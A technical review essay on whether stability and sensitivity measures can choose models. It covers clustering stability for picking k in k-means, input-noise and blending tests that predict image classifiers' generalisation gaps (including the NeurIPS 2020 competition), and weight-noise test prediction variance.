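Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that a grouping can be reproducible without being correct. Their theorem covers algorithms that find the best value of an objective, such as the average squared distance in k-means. If one grouping is strictly the best by that objective for the whole population, the disagreement between groupings from different samples goes to zero as the samples grow, because they all approach that same grouping.

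If the population is symmetric and has several equally good groupings that mirror one another, which one is found depends on chance in the sample, and groupings from different samples continue to disagree however much data there is. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that any tie between different best groupings has this effect, and Ben-David, Pál and Simon (2007) proved it for k-means in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*. With enough data, stability therefore indicates whether the objective has a single best solution, which need not depend on whether k is right.

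An example with three groups on a line shows this. Suppose the groups are very narrow and contain equal numbers of points, and the analyst wrongly sets k = 2, so k-means has to merge two neighbouring groups. If those two groups are a distance D apart, their shared centre lies halfway between them, and the average squared distance from a point to its assigned centre, over all the data, is (2/3) × (D/2)² = D²/6.

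With the groups at positions 0, 1 and 2, merging the left pair and merging the right pair both give an error of 1/6. In a real sample the groups differ slightly in size, and merging the middle group with the outer group that has fewer points gives the lower error. Each outer group is equally likely to be the smaller one, however large the sample, so two samples give different groupings half the time. When they do, they disagree about the middle third of the points. The expected disagreement is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or a third of the random level.

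With the groups at 0, 1 and 3, merging the left pair still gives an error of 1/6, but merging the right pair gives 4/6. If the sample had equal numbers of points at 0 and 1, the clustering would merge the right pair only if the group at 3 had less than a seventh as many points as either of the others. With a few hundred points this practically never happens, so the disagreement is zero. Moving one group has made k = 2 look perfectly stable, even though there are still three groups.

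A k that is too large can also look stable. Ben-David and colleagues consider data spread evenly within each of two intervals, 0 to 4 and 12 to 16, with k = 3. The algorithm has to split one interval. If both hold the same share of the data, the two possible splits are equally good and the result is unstable. If one interval holds slightly more, splitting it is the single best solution, and k = 3 is stable.

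For data spread evenly over one interval, the best solution for every k is to cut the interval into k equal pieces. Every k is then stable in large samples, even though the data contain no groups. Ben-Hur's rule is to take the largest stable k. It would select 3 for the groups at 0, 1 and 3 as long as k = 4 was unstable, but on this interval there is no largest stable k. Since real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability is not a suitable tool for choosing k.

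### What finite samples can still reveal

In a finite sample, the disagreement is usually small but not zero, and its size may still be informative. Shamir and Tishby (2007), in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples*, argue that the important quantity is how fast the disagreement shrinks as the sample size n grows. For k-means with a single best solution, it typically shrinks like a constant divided by √n, and the constant depends on k.

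The constant depends largely on where the boundaries between groups fall. Boundaries shift slightly from sample to sample, and the points that change group are the ones a boundary passes over. For a single boundary on a line,

disagreement ≈ (density of points at the boundary) × (distance the boundary shifts)

The shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so multiplying the disagreement by √n removes the effect of sample size. An analyst comparing values of k on samples of the same size can skip this step, because the factor is the same for every k.

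Shamir and Tishby worked this out for three normally distributed groups with standard deviation 1, centred at −μ, 0 and μ and containing 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the data. At k = 2, the two small groups merge and the boundary falls at −μ/4, fairly close to the middle group. At k = 3, the boundaries fall at −μ/2 and μ/2, where points are much sparser. At k = 4, a boundary has to cut through a group. For μ = 8 and large samples, the scaled disagreement given by their formulas is 0.0004 or less for k = 3, at least 0.019 for k = 2 and at least 0.4 for k = 4. This makes the correct choice, k = 3, about 50 times more stable than k = 2. In simulations with up to about four million points, the method did not fail more often as the sample grew.

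*Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering* (Shamir and Tishby, 2008) extends the analysis to a wide class of distributions. The extension assumes that the algorithm finds a unique best solution and that the data have a continuous density without heavy tails. The scaled disagreements must also differ substantially between values of k. If one is 100 times the other, the chance of ranking them wrongly from a single pair of clusterings for each k is at most about 14% in large samples. At a ratio of 10 the bound is 72%, which is almost no guarantee, though averaging over many pairs should be more reliable. *On the Reliability of Clustering Stability in the Large Sample Regime* (Shamir and Tishby, 2008) gives conditions under which the argument also applies to several other families of clustering algorithms.

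By this argument, stability still distinguishes between values of k in large samples, but the most stable k can be wrong. If the earlier groups at 0, 1 and 3 now have a standard deviation of 0.2, the k = 2 boundary falls at 1.75, in a nearly empty region. One of the k = 3 boundaries falls at 0.5, where the density is about 100 times higher. The boundaries shift by similar amounts, so k = 2 remains more stable after scaling. If the third group were at 2.2 instead, the k = 2 boundary would be only 0.35 from the centre of the middle group, and k = 3 would be more stable.

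Shamir and Tishby saw the same pattern in a simulation with three groups, two of which were closer to each other than to the third. The most stable choice was k = 2. They call this "not unreasonable", since the data can be seen as two groups, one of which has two parts. An analyst who wants all three groups would still get the wrong k.

It is also hard to know when a sample is large enough. Suppose the narrow groups at 0, 1 and 2 contain 32%, 34% and 34% of the data. The single best solution for k = 2 now merges the groups at 0 and 1, but only about 60% of samples of 100 points would produce that merge, compared with over 99% of samples of 10,000. The same wrong k therefore looks unstable in small samples and stable in large ones.

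Shamir and Tishby prove that, for any sample size, there is a distribution whose scaled disagreement eventually vanishes but whose samples still give very different groupings at that size or a larger one. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008), in *Relating Clustering Stability to Properties of Cluster Boundaries*, likewise conclude that no guarantee can link finite-sample stability to its true value without strong assumptions about the data.

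### Random starting points

These theorems assume that the algorithm finds the best solution, but ordinary k-means often does not. It starts from randomly chosen centres, then repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points until nothing changes. Different starts can lead to different solutions, even on the same data.

Von Luxburg argues that this defect helps in choosing k. For two well-separated normal groups on a line, she describes a proof that k = 2 is stable if the algorithm starts with one centre in each group. With k = 3 and at least one starting centre in each group, the algorithm splits the first group in about half the runs and the second group in the rest. She suspects that switching between such solutions affects stability scores more than small shifts in the boundaries do, because it usually changes the grouping of many more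 points. She therefore attributes the theorem's pessimistic conclusion largely to its idealised algorithm.

Her argument is persuasive when k is too large, but less so when k is too small. In her example, k = 2 and there are three groups in a plane, at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). K-means nearly always merged the two closest groups when all three were equally large, so the wrong k looked stable, but the result varied between runs when the group at (5, 7) held 60% of the data. Random starts do not expose the error for the groups at 0, 1 and 3 either. If a run starts with the groups at 1 and 3 together, the boundary falls at 1, in the middle of a group, and later steps assign that whole group to the left-hand centre.

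In 2010, von Luxburg was cautiously optimistic about using stability to choose k for k-means, provided that the data contain a few compact, well-separated groups, closer to ten than a hundred. She noted that nobody had thoroughly compared the many versions of the procedure. Her results favour Ben-Hur's rule, which chooses the largest stable k, over choosing the most stable k. The largest stable k is the better guess if values that are too large tend to be unstable while values that are too small may be stable or unstable.

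## Image classifiers: noise in the input as a predictor of test error

Unlike clustering, image classification has test images with known labels, so researchers can check whether the model that varies least under noise is also the most accurate. This check matters most for networks that fit every training image, because their training accuracies are identical and the covariance formula and label flipping barely separate them. Several groups have therefore examined whether variation under input noise can predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

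### Steeper networks have larger gaps

Novak and colleagues calculated steepness directly instead of adding noise. Their measure is the norm of the input-output Jacobian, averaged over test images. The Jacobian is a table with one row per class and one column per input number, and each entry is the slope of that class's probability with respect to that input. Its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By the small-noise formula, the total variance of the probabilities is the square of this norm times the noise variance.

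Their largest experiment trained 335,671 fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The images came from CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. The networks ranged from 1 to 65,536 units wide and from 2 to 65 layers deep, and training used five optimisers and a range of learning rates, batch sizes and starting weights. The comparison for CIFAR-10 covers the 2,160 configurations that reached 100% training accuracy, most of them run from eight random starts.

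Among these networks, a larger Jacobian norm went with a larger generalisation gap, and the same held on the other data sets. The paper shows this in scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the correlation is hard to compare with later results. Parameter count would have been a poor substitute for the Jacobian norm, because the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data.

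Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single respect, which is better evidence because nothing else can explain the difference. They made four comparisons:

- Networks that learned randomly assigned labels had larger norms than networks that learned the true ones, although both fitted their training labels perfectly. This makes sense, because random labels force a network to separate images that look alike.
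- Data augmentation, here training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, lowered both the norm and the gap. Networks trained this way seldom reach 100% accuracy on the original images, which by itself would shrink the gap, so Novak and colleagues checked that test accuracy had risen too.
- Networks of ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative total and pass a positive total on unchanged, had smaller norms and gaps than networks of units whose output levels off.
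- Computing each weight update from a small batch of images gave smaller norms and gaps than computing it from the whole training set.

A second measure did less well. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, and the input crosses from one region to another whenever a unit switches on or off. Novak and colleagues counted these switches while sliding an image sideways. The count followed the gap in the first three paired comparisons but not in the fourth. It also failed to rank networks of different sizes, because a bigger network has more units to switch.

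The result of a noise test also depends on where the tester measures steepness. Novak and colleagues trained a network 128 times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured the norm along closed loops through the space of possible images. On a loop through three training images of different digits, the norm dropped sharply near each image and rose in between. On random loops, which don't pass near any real digit, it stayed roughly constant. A noise test that starts from random inputs therefore measures a part of the function that has little to do with test accuracy.

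### Single test images

Novak and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that a measure that ranks whole networks can also identify the individual images a network is likely to get wrong. Most images with the very largest norms were misclassified, but so were some with norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

Their algebra explains why. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If all the logits are about equally steep everywhere, then

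steepness of p ≈ constant × p × (1 − p)

With ten classes, the constant lies between 1.05 and 1.41 times the typical steepness of a logit. The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.0099 when p is either 0.99 or 0.01, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image is as insensitive to noise as one that is confidently right. A large norm is a reasonable warning for a single image, but the network can still be wrong when the norm is small.

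### From output variance to test loss

Forouzesh and colleagues added actual noise and measured the logits, before the softmax function converts them into probabilities. They drew a normally distributed number with standard deviation s = 0.1 for each input value and recorded how far each of the K logits moved:

Δₖ = fₖ(x + ξ) − fₖ(x)

Their sensitivity S is the variance of the average movement, taken over images and noise draws and then averaged over training runs:

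S = average over runs of Var[(Δ₁ + … + Δ_K)/K]

Averaging over the logits is an odd choice, because S then measures the one component of their movement that cannot affect the prediction. Noise that raises every logit by 1 changes the average but not the probabilities, while noise that raises one logit by 1 and lowers another by 1 may flip the prediction without changing the average. S is informative only to the extent that the logits move independently, in which case the variance of their average is 1/K of the variance of a typical logit.

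The argument from S to test loss has five steps:

1. *Small noise.* Treat the network as a straight line over the range of the noise, so that each Δₖ is a slope times the noise.
2. *Random weights.* Without added constants, a ReLU network's output is its slope times its input. The output and its response to noise are then the same weighted sum, applied to the image in one case and to the noise in the other. Suppose that the weights are independent normal numbers with mean zero, and that the input values are independent with mean square σₓ². Then the variance of the average logit across networks is S × σₓ²/s². The constants in each layer contribute another term, which Forouzesh and colleagues drop because it was very small or zero in most of their networks.
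3. *Softmax.* Treat the softmax as a straight line too, around the point where all logits are zero, and assume that the logits are independent. The variance term of the squared error is then (K − 1)/K × S × σₓ²/s².
4. *No bias and no label noise.* Drop the other two terms, so that the squared error equals the variance.
5. *From squared error to cross-entropy.* The networks' actual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p. Approximate it by √(squared error/2).

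Together these give

test loss ≈ √[½ × (K − 1)/K × S × σₓ²/s²]

For networks that see the same images and the same noise, the formula implies that quadrupling S doubles the loss.

Few of these assumptions hold for a trained network. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Steps 3 and 5 also conflict. Step 3 applies near a point where every class has the same probability, while step 5 requires a confident network that gives all the remaining probability to a single wrong class. Step 5 also replaces −log p with 1 − p. The two are close when p is 0.9 (0.105 and 0.1) but far apart when p is 0.01 (4.6 and 0.99), so the approximation is worst for the confident mistakes that contribute most to the loss.

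Forouzesh and colleagues justify step 4, the weakest in the argument, by noting that their networks have near-zero training loss. Training loss approximates bias only when training data is unlimited, and most of their CIFAR-10 experiments used only 1,000 training images. Networks can fit 1,000 images perfectly from every random start and still all give the same wrong answer for a new image, an error that counts as bias.

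In the paper's own experiments, the formula was a poor match for ResNets trained on 1,000 images, and the match improved with more training images. The match was also poor early in training, while the bias was still large. One of the main arguments for the method is that scarce labelled data need not be set aside for validation. These results weaken that argument, because the bias is hardest to ignore when data are scarce.

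Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that S cannot fully capture the error that random labels add, because S does not depend on labels. This is consistent with the comparison by Novak and colleagues. Training on random labels makes the function steeper, which a noise test can detect, but the test cannot detect errors in the labels used for scoring.

### How well sensitivity predicts loss

In the main experiment, Forouzesh and colleagues trained several families of convolutional networks, then the standard type for images, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied the number of units within each family. They averaged each network's results over 10 runs. Despite the crude derivation, the correlation between the logarithm of S and the logarithm of the test loss was 0.97.

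The range of networks helps to explain so high a figure. Some of them started from standard normal weights, which are far larger than the starting weights in common use. For a fully connected network with M hidden layers of H units, D inputs and such weights, the paper derives

S = (D/K) × (H/2)^M × s²

With four hidden layers, widening every layer from 100 to 500 units multiplies S by 5⁴ = 625. Over such a wide range, even a rough relationship produces a high correlation. Averaging over 10 runs also raises the correlation by removing random variation between training runs, but a practitioner usually has only one trained network of each kind.

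A second comparison was closer to choosing a model in practice. It covered four standard designs (VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34) trained on CIFAR-10 to test accuracies of up to 87%. The correlation between S and test loss fell to 0.648, so a linear fit on S accounts for about 42% of the variation in loss.

The formula also predicts that a deep, narrow network will have a lower S than a shallow, wide one with the same H^M. When the researchers matched (H/2)^M instead, using a 4-layer network with 500 units per layer and a 5-layer network with 165, the two had the same S and the same loss after training. Narrower 5-layer networks did better than the wide 4-layer one. Dropout and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, lowered both S and the loss.

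Forouzesh and colleagues found that S measured before training predicted the loss after training, which would allow designs to be chosen with very little computation. This worked only for networks that started from standard normal weights and used no regularisation. The usual initialisation methods scale the weights so that S is the same at every width, so S can't be used to compare networks of different widths.

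### Before or after the softmax

The comparison of four designs also included three other measures. The two Jacobian norms took more than ten times as long to compute as S.

| Measure | Correlation with test loss | Seconds to compute |
|---|---|---|
| S, from the logits | 0.648 | 0.085 |
| Jacobian norm of the logits | 0.414 | 1.165 |
| S, from the probabilities | 0.381 | 0.086 |
| Jacobian norm of the probabilities | 0.116 | 1.166 |

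Both measures did worse after the softmax, because the probabilities of a confident prediction barely change when the logits move. Suppose noise moves the difference between a two-class network's logits up or down by 1. If the difference was 0, the probability of the first class moves from 0.50 to 0.73 or 0.27. If the difference was 10, the probability starts at 0.99995 and stays above 0.9998. The logits moved equally far in both cases, but a measurement on the probabilities would detect almost no change in the second, even if the prediction was wrong.

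Novak and colleagues reported the opposite, that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. The most likely explanation is that Novak and colleagues compared their measure with the gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues compared theirs with cross-entropy loss. Doubling all the logits leaves every prediction, and therefore accuracy, unchanged, but it quadruples S and roughly doubles the loss on confident mistakes. Part of the correlation between S and loss may therefore reflect only the size of the logits.

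An experiment in the appendix of Forouzesh and colleagues' paper supports this reading. It used two kinds of 4-layer network trained on part of MNIST. The correlation between S and test loss was 0.958, but the correlation between S and the share of misclassified images was −0.757, so the less sensitive networks tended to make more mistakes. After calibration, which rescales the logits so that confidence matches accuracy, the correlation between S and the share of misclassified images was 0.087, which is practically zero.

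The experiment was small and used easy images, and the loss had a correlation of −0.797 with mistakes before calibration. But the experiment shows that a measure can predict the loss almost perfectly and still select the less accurate network, so a tester who cares about accuracy should check S against accuracy.

### The 2020 competition

Researchers who propose a measure usually also choose the networks on which to test it. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which entrants could not choose the networks. They submitted a program that received a trained network and its training data, but no test data, and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps.

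The organisers used eight sets of convolutional networks, 550 networks in total, trained on small images of objects, house numbers, flowers, pets and clothing. They trained nearly all of them to almost perfect training accuracy, but two networks with the same architecture could still differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy. Entrants could download two of the sets. The organisers used two more to score entries for a public leaderboard and the last four, which stayed hidden, to choose the winners.

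The scoring used pairs of networks. For each pair, the organisers noted which network had the larger submitted number and which had the larger gap. They then calculated how much information the first ordering gives about the second, as a share of the maximum possible. On a scale of 0 to 100, and ignoring ties, a measure that orders half the pairs correctly scores 0, one that orders 77% correctly scores about 22, and one that orders 90% correctly scores about 53. (A measure that always gets the order backwards would score 100, because this kind of calculation ignores direction.)

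The organisers repeated the calculation within groups of networks that shared settings such as depth or learning rate, and kept the lowest result. This prevents a measure from scoring well only because it tracks a setting like depth.

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry. They argue against arbitrary noise because it can push an image into a region the network has never encountered, where even a network that does well on test images answers more or less at random. Instead, they averaged pairs of training images from the same class, pixel by pixel, and counted how often the network misclassified the blend. This moves each image towards another real example. It can also expose memorised wrong labels, because if a dog is mislabelled as a cat, its blend with a real cat is likely to be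 misclassified.

Their entry multiplied this error rate by an index of how tightly the network's first layer clusters the images of each class. They also submitted two measures based on the margin, an estimate of how far an image is from the boundary between classes. They calculated one on blended images and the other on images augmented by changes such as altered contrast, zooming and mirroring.

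| Measure | CIFAR-10 set (downloadable) | House-number set (downloadable) | Average of two leaderboard sets | Average of four final sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending error × clustering index | 0.0 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 22.9 |
| Margin on blended images | 1.1 | 47.3 | 38.9 | 13.9 |
| Margin on augmented images | 5.7 | 44.6 | 35.0 | 9.3 |

Both margin measures clearly beat the eventual winner on the leaderboard sets but clearly lost to it on the final sets. The winner scored zero on the downloadable CIFAR-10 networks but 25.9 on a final set that used CIFAR-10 with a different architecture. These reversals are more informative than the winning score because they show that a measure's success on one collection of networks is a poor guide to its success on another.

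In the runner-up, *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) altered the training images with changes such as mirroring, cropping, stronger colours and an edge filter, and penalised a network each time its prediction changed. If the prediction stayed the same, the penalty was the change in its probability. They set the size of each penalty by trial and error, with the largest for a prediction that changed after mirroring combined with stronger colours. Their best submission also scored much lower in the final phase (10.6) than in the public one (41.8).

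One of their three submissions also penalised changes under a small disturbance designed to alter the prediction as much as possible. It had the lowest scores of the three, 33.7 and 9.2, but the submissions also differed in their other penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this one.

### Measuring the whole response curve

The winning entry tested only one blending strength, the even mixture. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) argue that this discards information, because two networks can have the same accuracy at full strength but different accuracies at lower strengths. After the competition, they measured accuracy at a range of strengths α, using blends of the form (1 − α) × image + α × other image, and plotted the result as a curve.

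The Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality, summarises the curve in one number. It adds up accuracy from zero strength to each higher strength and compares the running total with that of an ideal network whose accuracy stays at 100%. The score is the area between the two running totals divided by the area under the ideal one, and an unaffected network scores 0.

Suppose the accuracies of two networks both fall from 100% to 50% at full strength. The first declines steadily from the start, and its Gi-score is 1/6, or about 0.17. The second stays at 100% until half strength and then declines steadily, and its Gi-score is 1/24, or about 0.04. Testing only at full strength would not distinguish them. The Gi-score gives the most weight to early losses because they are included in every later total.

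The best version of the Gi-score averaged 21.41 over all eight sets, almost the same as the competition winner's 21.43 and above the 17.48 for even blending alone. Combining the Gi-score with even blending raised the average to 23.62. These gains are modest, and Schiff and colleagues had an advantage over the entrants because they could compare many variants on networks whose test results were already available. The combination also requires a collection of networks, because it depends on how the two scores vary across them.

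No variant scored well on every set of networks. The variant with the best average scored 41.75 on the house-number networks but 0.84 on one of the CIFAR-10 sets. Another variant scored 24.84 on that CIFAR-10 set, far more than almost any other measure, but only 1.64 on one of the sets where the first had done well. A tester with a new set of networks would not know which variant to trust.

Schiff and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise, the most literal version of the noise test, and found that blending predicted the gap better. Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner similarly found that random pixel noise predicted overfitting much less well than shifts and rotations did.

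A further experiment suggests that a disturbance works best when it matches the way the new data differ from the training data. Schiff and colleagues trained their own VGG and ResNet networks, disturbed the test images by rotation, shifting or colour changes, and used the response to the same disturbance on training images to predict the gap. The Gi-score ranged from 15 to 59 and beat two simpler summaries of accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons. Most of these scores are well above the competition averages, though the networks also differ. The task was also easier because the tester knew exactly how the new data would differ from the old, which nobody knows in ordinary use.

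Choosing how much to disturb the input still required judgement. Schiff and colleagues rotated photographs of objects through a full circle but house numbers by at most 90 degrees either way, because turning a digit further can change its meaning.

### Correlations that depend on the training settings

Sensitivity to noise can correlate strongly with test error across many networks and still be useless for choosing between similar ones. Suppose two narrow networks have sensitivities of 8 and 10 and test errors of 22% and 20%, while two wide networks have sensitivities of 2 and 4 and errors of 12% and 10%. Across all four, the correlation between sensitivity and error is 0.87, but within each pair the less sensitive network has the higher error. The correlation comes from the difference in width, which the tester already knew.

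In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, varying common training settings one by one, and evaluated more than 40 generalization measures. Some were promising, but others failed unexpectedly.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that averages of the kind used in that study can hide failures. It uses 1.6 million comparisons to examine 24 of the measures separately in many environments, each a particular combination of data and training settings. Each of the 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one environment. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the environments based on house numbers, but none was reliable across both house numbers and CIFAR-10.

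Judging a measure by whether it is always wrong in some environment is strict, and a measure that fails this test may still be useful on average. But the average is of limited help to someone choosing between two particular networks, because that person works in one environment and usually cannot tell whether it is one where the measure fails. The competition addressed the same weakness by keeping the lowest score across groupings, which may be one reason the winning scores were so low.

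*Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. It evaluates measures on CIFAR-10 and on images of clothing, using three convolutional designs, including a 50-layer ResNet. The measures include parameter counts, margins and several based on the size of the weights, so the paper is only indirectly relevant to input noise. The experiments on input noise described above used fully connected or convolutional networks and mostly small images, so they do not show whether the link between sensitivity and test error holds for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words.

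## Noise in the weights of trained networks

Adding noise to a network's weights leaves the input and its correct answer unchanged, whereas a tester who adds noise to an image must first decide which changes should not affect the answer. Weight noise also suits language models, because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a small random amount. In practice, engineers also change the weights of trained networks when they round them to save memory, remove some of them to save time (pruning), or train the network further on new data. However, the tester needs access to the weights, which developers of commercial models often keep private.

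### Variance around one trained network

Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, treats all these changes as small random disturbances of the weights. Test prediction variance, or TPV, is the average squared change in the output when a disturbance δw moves the weights away from their trained values w\*:

TPV = average over test inputs x and disturbances δw of |f(x; w\* + δw) − f(x; w\*)|²

In TPV, only the disturbance to the trained weights varies, whereas the textbook variance comes from retraining the network. The two can differ widely. Suppose one network classifies a photograph as a cat and another, trained from a different random start, classifies it as a dog, and a little noise in the weights barely changes either output. Variance over retraining is then large, while TPV around each network is close to zero.

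If the disturbances are small and average to zero, and the test labels contain no errors, the expected error of the disturbed network splits into two parts:

expected squared error = TPV + average of [f(x; w\*) − f\*(x)]²

Arpit calls the second part squared bias. Unlike the textbook bias, it is the error of one particular network, so it includes every mistake the network makes because it fitted chance features of its training data. Overfitting therefore raises the second part but need not raise TPV. Arpit acknowledges that any link between TPV and the test loss of the undisturbed network is empirical.

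For small disturbances, the straight-line approximation used for input noise works here too, with slopes taken with respect to the weights. Write J(x) for the row of these slopes at input x. Squaring the change in the output and averaging gives

TPV ≈ Tr(HC)

Here H, the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the test inputs, describes the geometry of the trained network, and C is the covariance matrix of the disturbances. The trace Tr(HC) is the sum of the products of matching entries of H and C. The formula uses no test labels.

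A network with two weights shows why the separation matters. Suppose that at every input the output has a slope of 10 with respect to the first weight and 1 with respect to the second. If the noise in the two weights is independent, TPV is 100 times the noise variance in the first weight plus the noise variance in the second. A variance of 0.01 in each weight gives a TPV of 1.01. If the total variance is still 0.02 but is all in the first weight, TPV is 2, and if it is all in the second, TPV is 0.02. The same network can therefore look very stable or very unstable, depending on which weight has the noise.

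Rounding is the simplest real source of weight noise. If it moves each weight by a random amount up to q/2, where q is the step size, the variance per weight is q²/12 and TPV is about (q²/12) × Tr(H), so halving the step cuts TPV to a quarter. Training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, leaves a similar kind of noise. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep jittering around their best values. Arpit derives a TPV for this jitter that grows in proportion to the learning rate and shrinks as the batches get larger.

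When a network trained with squared error fits its training data closely, Tr(H) is approximately the total curvature of the training loss. Such a network therefore has low TPV under rounding or SGD noise if its loss is flat around the trained weights. This is consistent with an old hypothesis that networks in flat minima predict better on new data.

### Label noise and the number of parameters

Errors in the training labels disturb the weights indirectly, because the fit follows the errors. For linear regression with n examples and d features, where d is much larger than n, Arpit recovers a known result:

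TPV ≈ σ² × n/d

σ² is the variance of the label noise, and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1. A rough derivation explains the n/d. With so many features, the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, and each has a squared length of about d. The smallest change in the weights that absorbs an error ε in one label points along that example's input and has a squared length of ε²/d. A new input turns this change into a prediction error whose variance equals the squared length. Adding up n such errors gives σ²n/d.

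With σ² = 1 and n = 100, TPV falls from about 0.1 at d = 1,000 to about 0.01 at d = 10,000. In this linear case, the variance around one trained model equals the variance across models retrained on the same inputs with fresh label errors.

The larger model has lower variance but does not necessarily predict better. Arpit assumes that the true weights are a combination of the training inputs, which removes the bias. If the true weights point in an unrelated direction, the fit recovers on average a share n/d of their squared length, which is 10% at d = 1,000 and 1% at d = 10,000. The model with a TPV of 0.01 would then miss nearly all of the signal. Rocks and Mehta saw the same pattern in plain linear regression.

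For nonlinear networks, Arpit derives

TPV ≈ σ² × [B₁/s₁² + B₂/s₂² + …]

Each term corresponds to one direction in which the weights can move. A step of length 1 in that direction moves the training outputs by a total distance sᵢ and a test output by an average squared distance Bᵢ. The largest terms come from directions that hardly affect the training outputs but strongly affect the test outputs. Fitting a label error along such a direction takes a long step, which changes the test predictions a lot.

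The effect of rounding noise depends mainly on the directions with the largest movements, because they dominate Tr(H). Arpit trained the same small network on artificial data with seven strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Tr(H) had a strong negative correlation with sensitivity to label noise, and the network with the lowest Tr(H) was the most sensitive of the seven. Adding equal random noise to every weight is therefore a poor guide to a network's sensitivity to wrong labels.

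Computing the label-noise formula exactly was impractical even for moderately large image networks, so Arpit estimates it by briefly refitting on noisy labels. The tester adds noise to the network's own logits on the training inputs, trains a copy of the network to match these noisy targets, and measures how much the outputs change. This estimate has the same weakness as the covariance formula. If the copy trains until it reproduces the noisy targets exactly, its TPV on the training inputs is σ² for any network.

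The extra training must therefore stop before it reaches a perfect fit, and the result depends on where it stops. Arpit used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for CIFAR networks, 10⁻⁶ for pet photographs and 10⁻⁸ for ImageNet, a large photograph collection on which the noisy targets were very hard to fit. A tester would have to make similar choices for each new problem.

### The same variance on training and test inputs

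Arpit proves that if every weight receives independent noise of the same size, TPV on the training inputs approaches TPV on test inputs as the network becomes very wide and the sample very large. Experiments on 324 configurations of artificial data and small networks, 108 with label noise and 216 with SGD noise, suggest that this holds well beyond the conditions of the proof. The networks had two to four layers and were 1 or 256 units wide, and the training sets had 10 or 1,000 examples.

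TPV varied by more than five orders of magnitude between configurations. With 1,000 training examples, the values on training and test inputs were nearly equal, even for networks one unit wide. With 10 examples, they often differed widely. Arpit discarded runs in which the disturbance was too large for the linear approximation. On CIFAR-10, the two values disagreed with a single training image, mostly agreed to within 50% with 10 images, and matched closely with 10,000 images.

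In these experiments, TPV on the training inputs closely matched TPV on new inputs, so a tester can measure it without new data. The match was just as close for networks with large generalisation gaps as for networks with small ones. Comparing the two values therefore cannot reveal overfitting, as it could have done without test labels if overfitted networks were steadier on their training inputs than on new ones.

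TPV on the training inputs and TPV on the test inputs no longer match when the noise is large. In one experiment with label noise of standard deviation 0.1, training TPV levelled off near σ² as the networks grew wider, while test TPV kept falling. The mismatch arose because the copies had fitted the added noise, so it is not evidence that the original networks had overfitted.

### Choosing between networks on real data

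If the difference is uninformative, the level of TPV may still help, at least for comparing networks. Arpit tested this on three real image datasets, measuring TPV only on the training images.

The first experiment used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and ResNets of four widths, from about 176,000 to 2.8 million parameters. Arpit trained networks of each width with the same five combinations of weight decay, dropout and label smoothing (which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others). One combination gave the lowest test loss at all four widths, and selecting by TPV gave the same combination each time. The two combinations with little or no regularisation had the highest TPV.

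The second used 3,680 pet photographs in 37 categories, with 10% of the labels wrong. Arpit adapted four pretrained networks to the task, using five training recipes for each. Within each network, recipes with lower TPV consistently had higher accuracy on correctly labelled validation images. Across the four networks the relationship was weaker, and networks with similar TPV differed in accuracy.

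The third compared seven ready-made ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images and five draws of noise. Networks with lower TPV were typically more accurate.

These results are promising but limited. Each comparison had at most seven candidates to rank, and Arpit shows the real-data results as scatter plots without correlation coefficients. The experiments also include no comparison with the obvious alternative of setting aside some labelled training images for validation.

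A more serious problem is that the correlation can change sign. Networks with lower TPV tend to have lower test loss when training loss is low, but the relationship typically reverses when training loss is high. Arpit increased label smoothing in fully connected networks from 0 to 0.9, and TPV fell throughout. Test loss fell at first, then rose once the smoothing was strong enough to make the networks underfit. Dropout had the same effect. Underfitting can lower TPV because a network that has learned almost nothing is very stable, much like a constant function.

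The sign also changes during training. Arpit trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with 30% of the labels wrong. TPV rose for about 125 epochs, then fell while validation accuracy rose. By the time TPV began to fall, the network's accuracy on the partly wrong training labels had levelled off near 100%, so it had already memorised most of the errors. In two small language models trained to classify text with 20% of the labels wrong, TPV also peaked at about the time the models finished fitting the labels.

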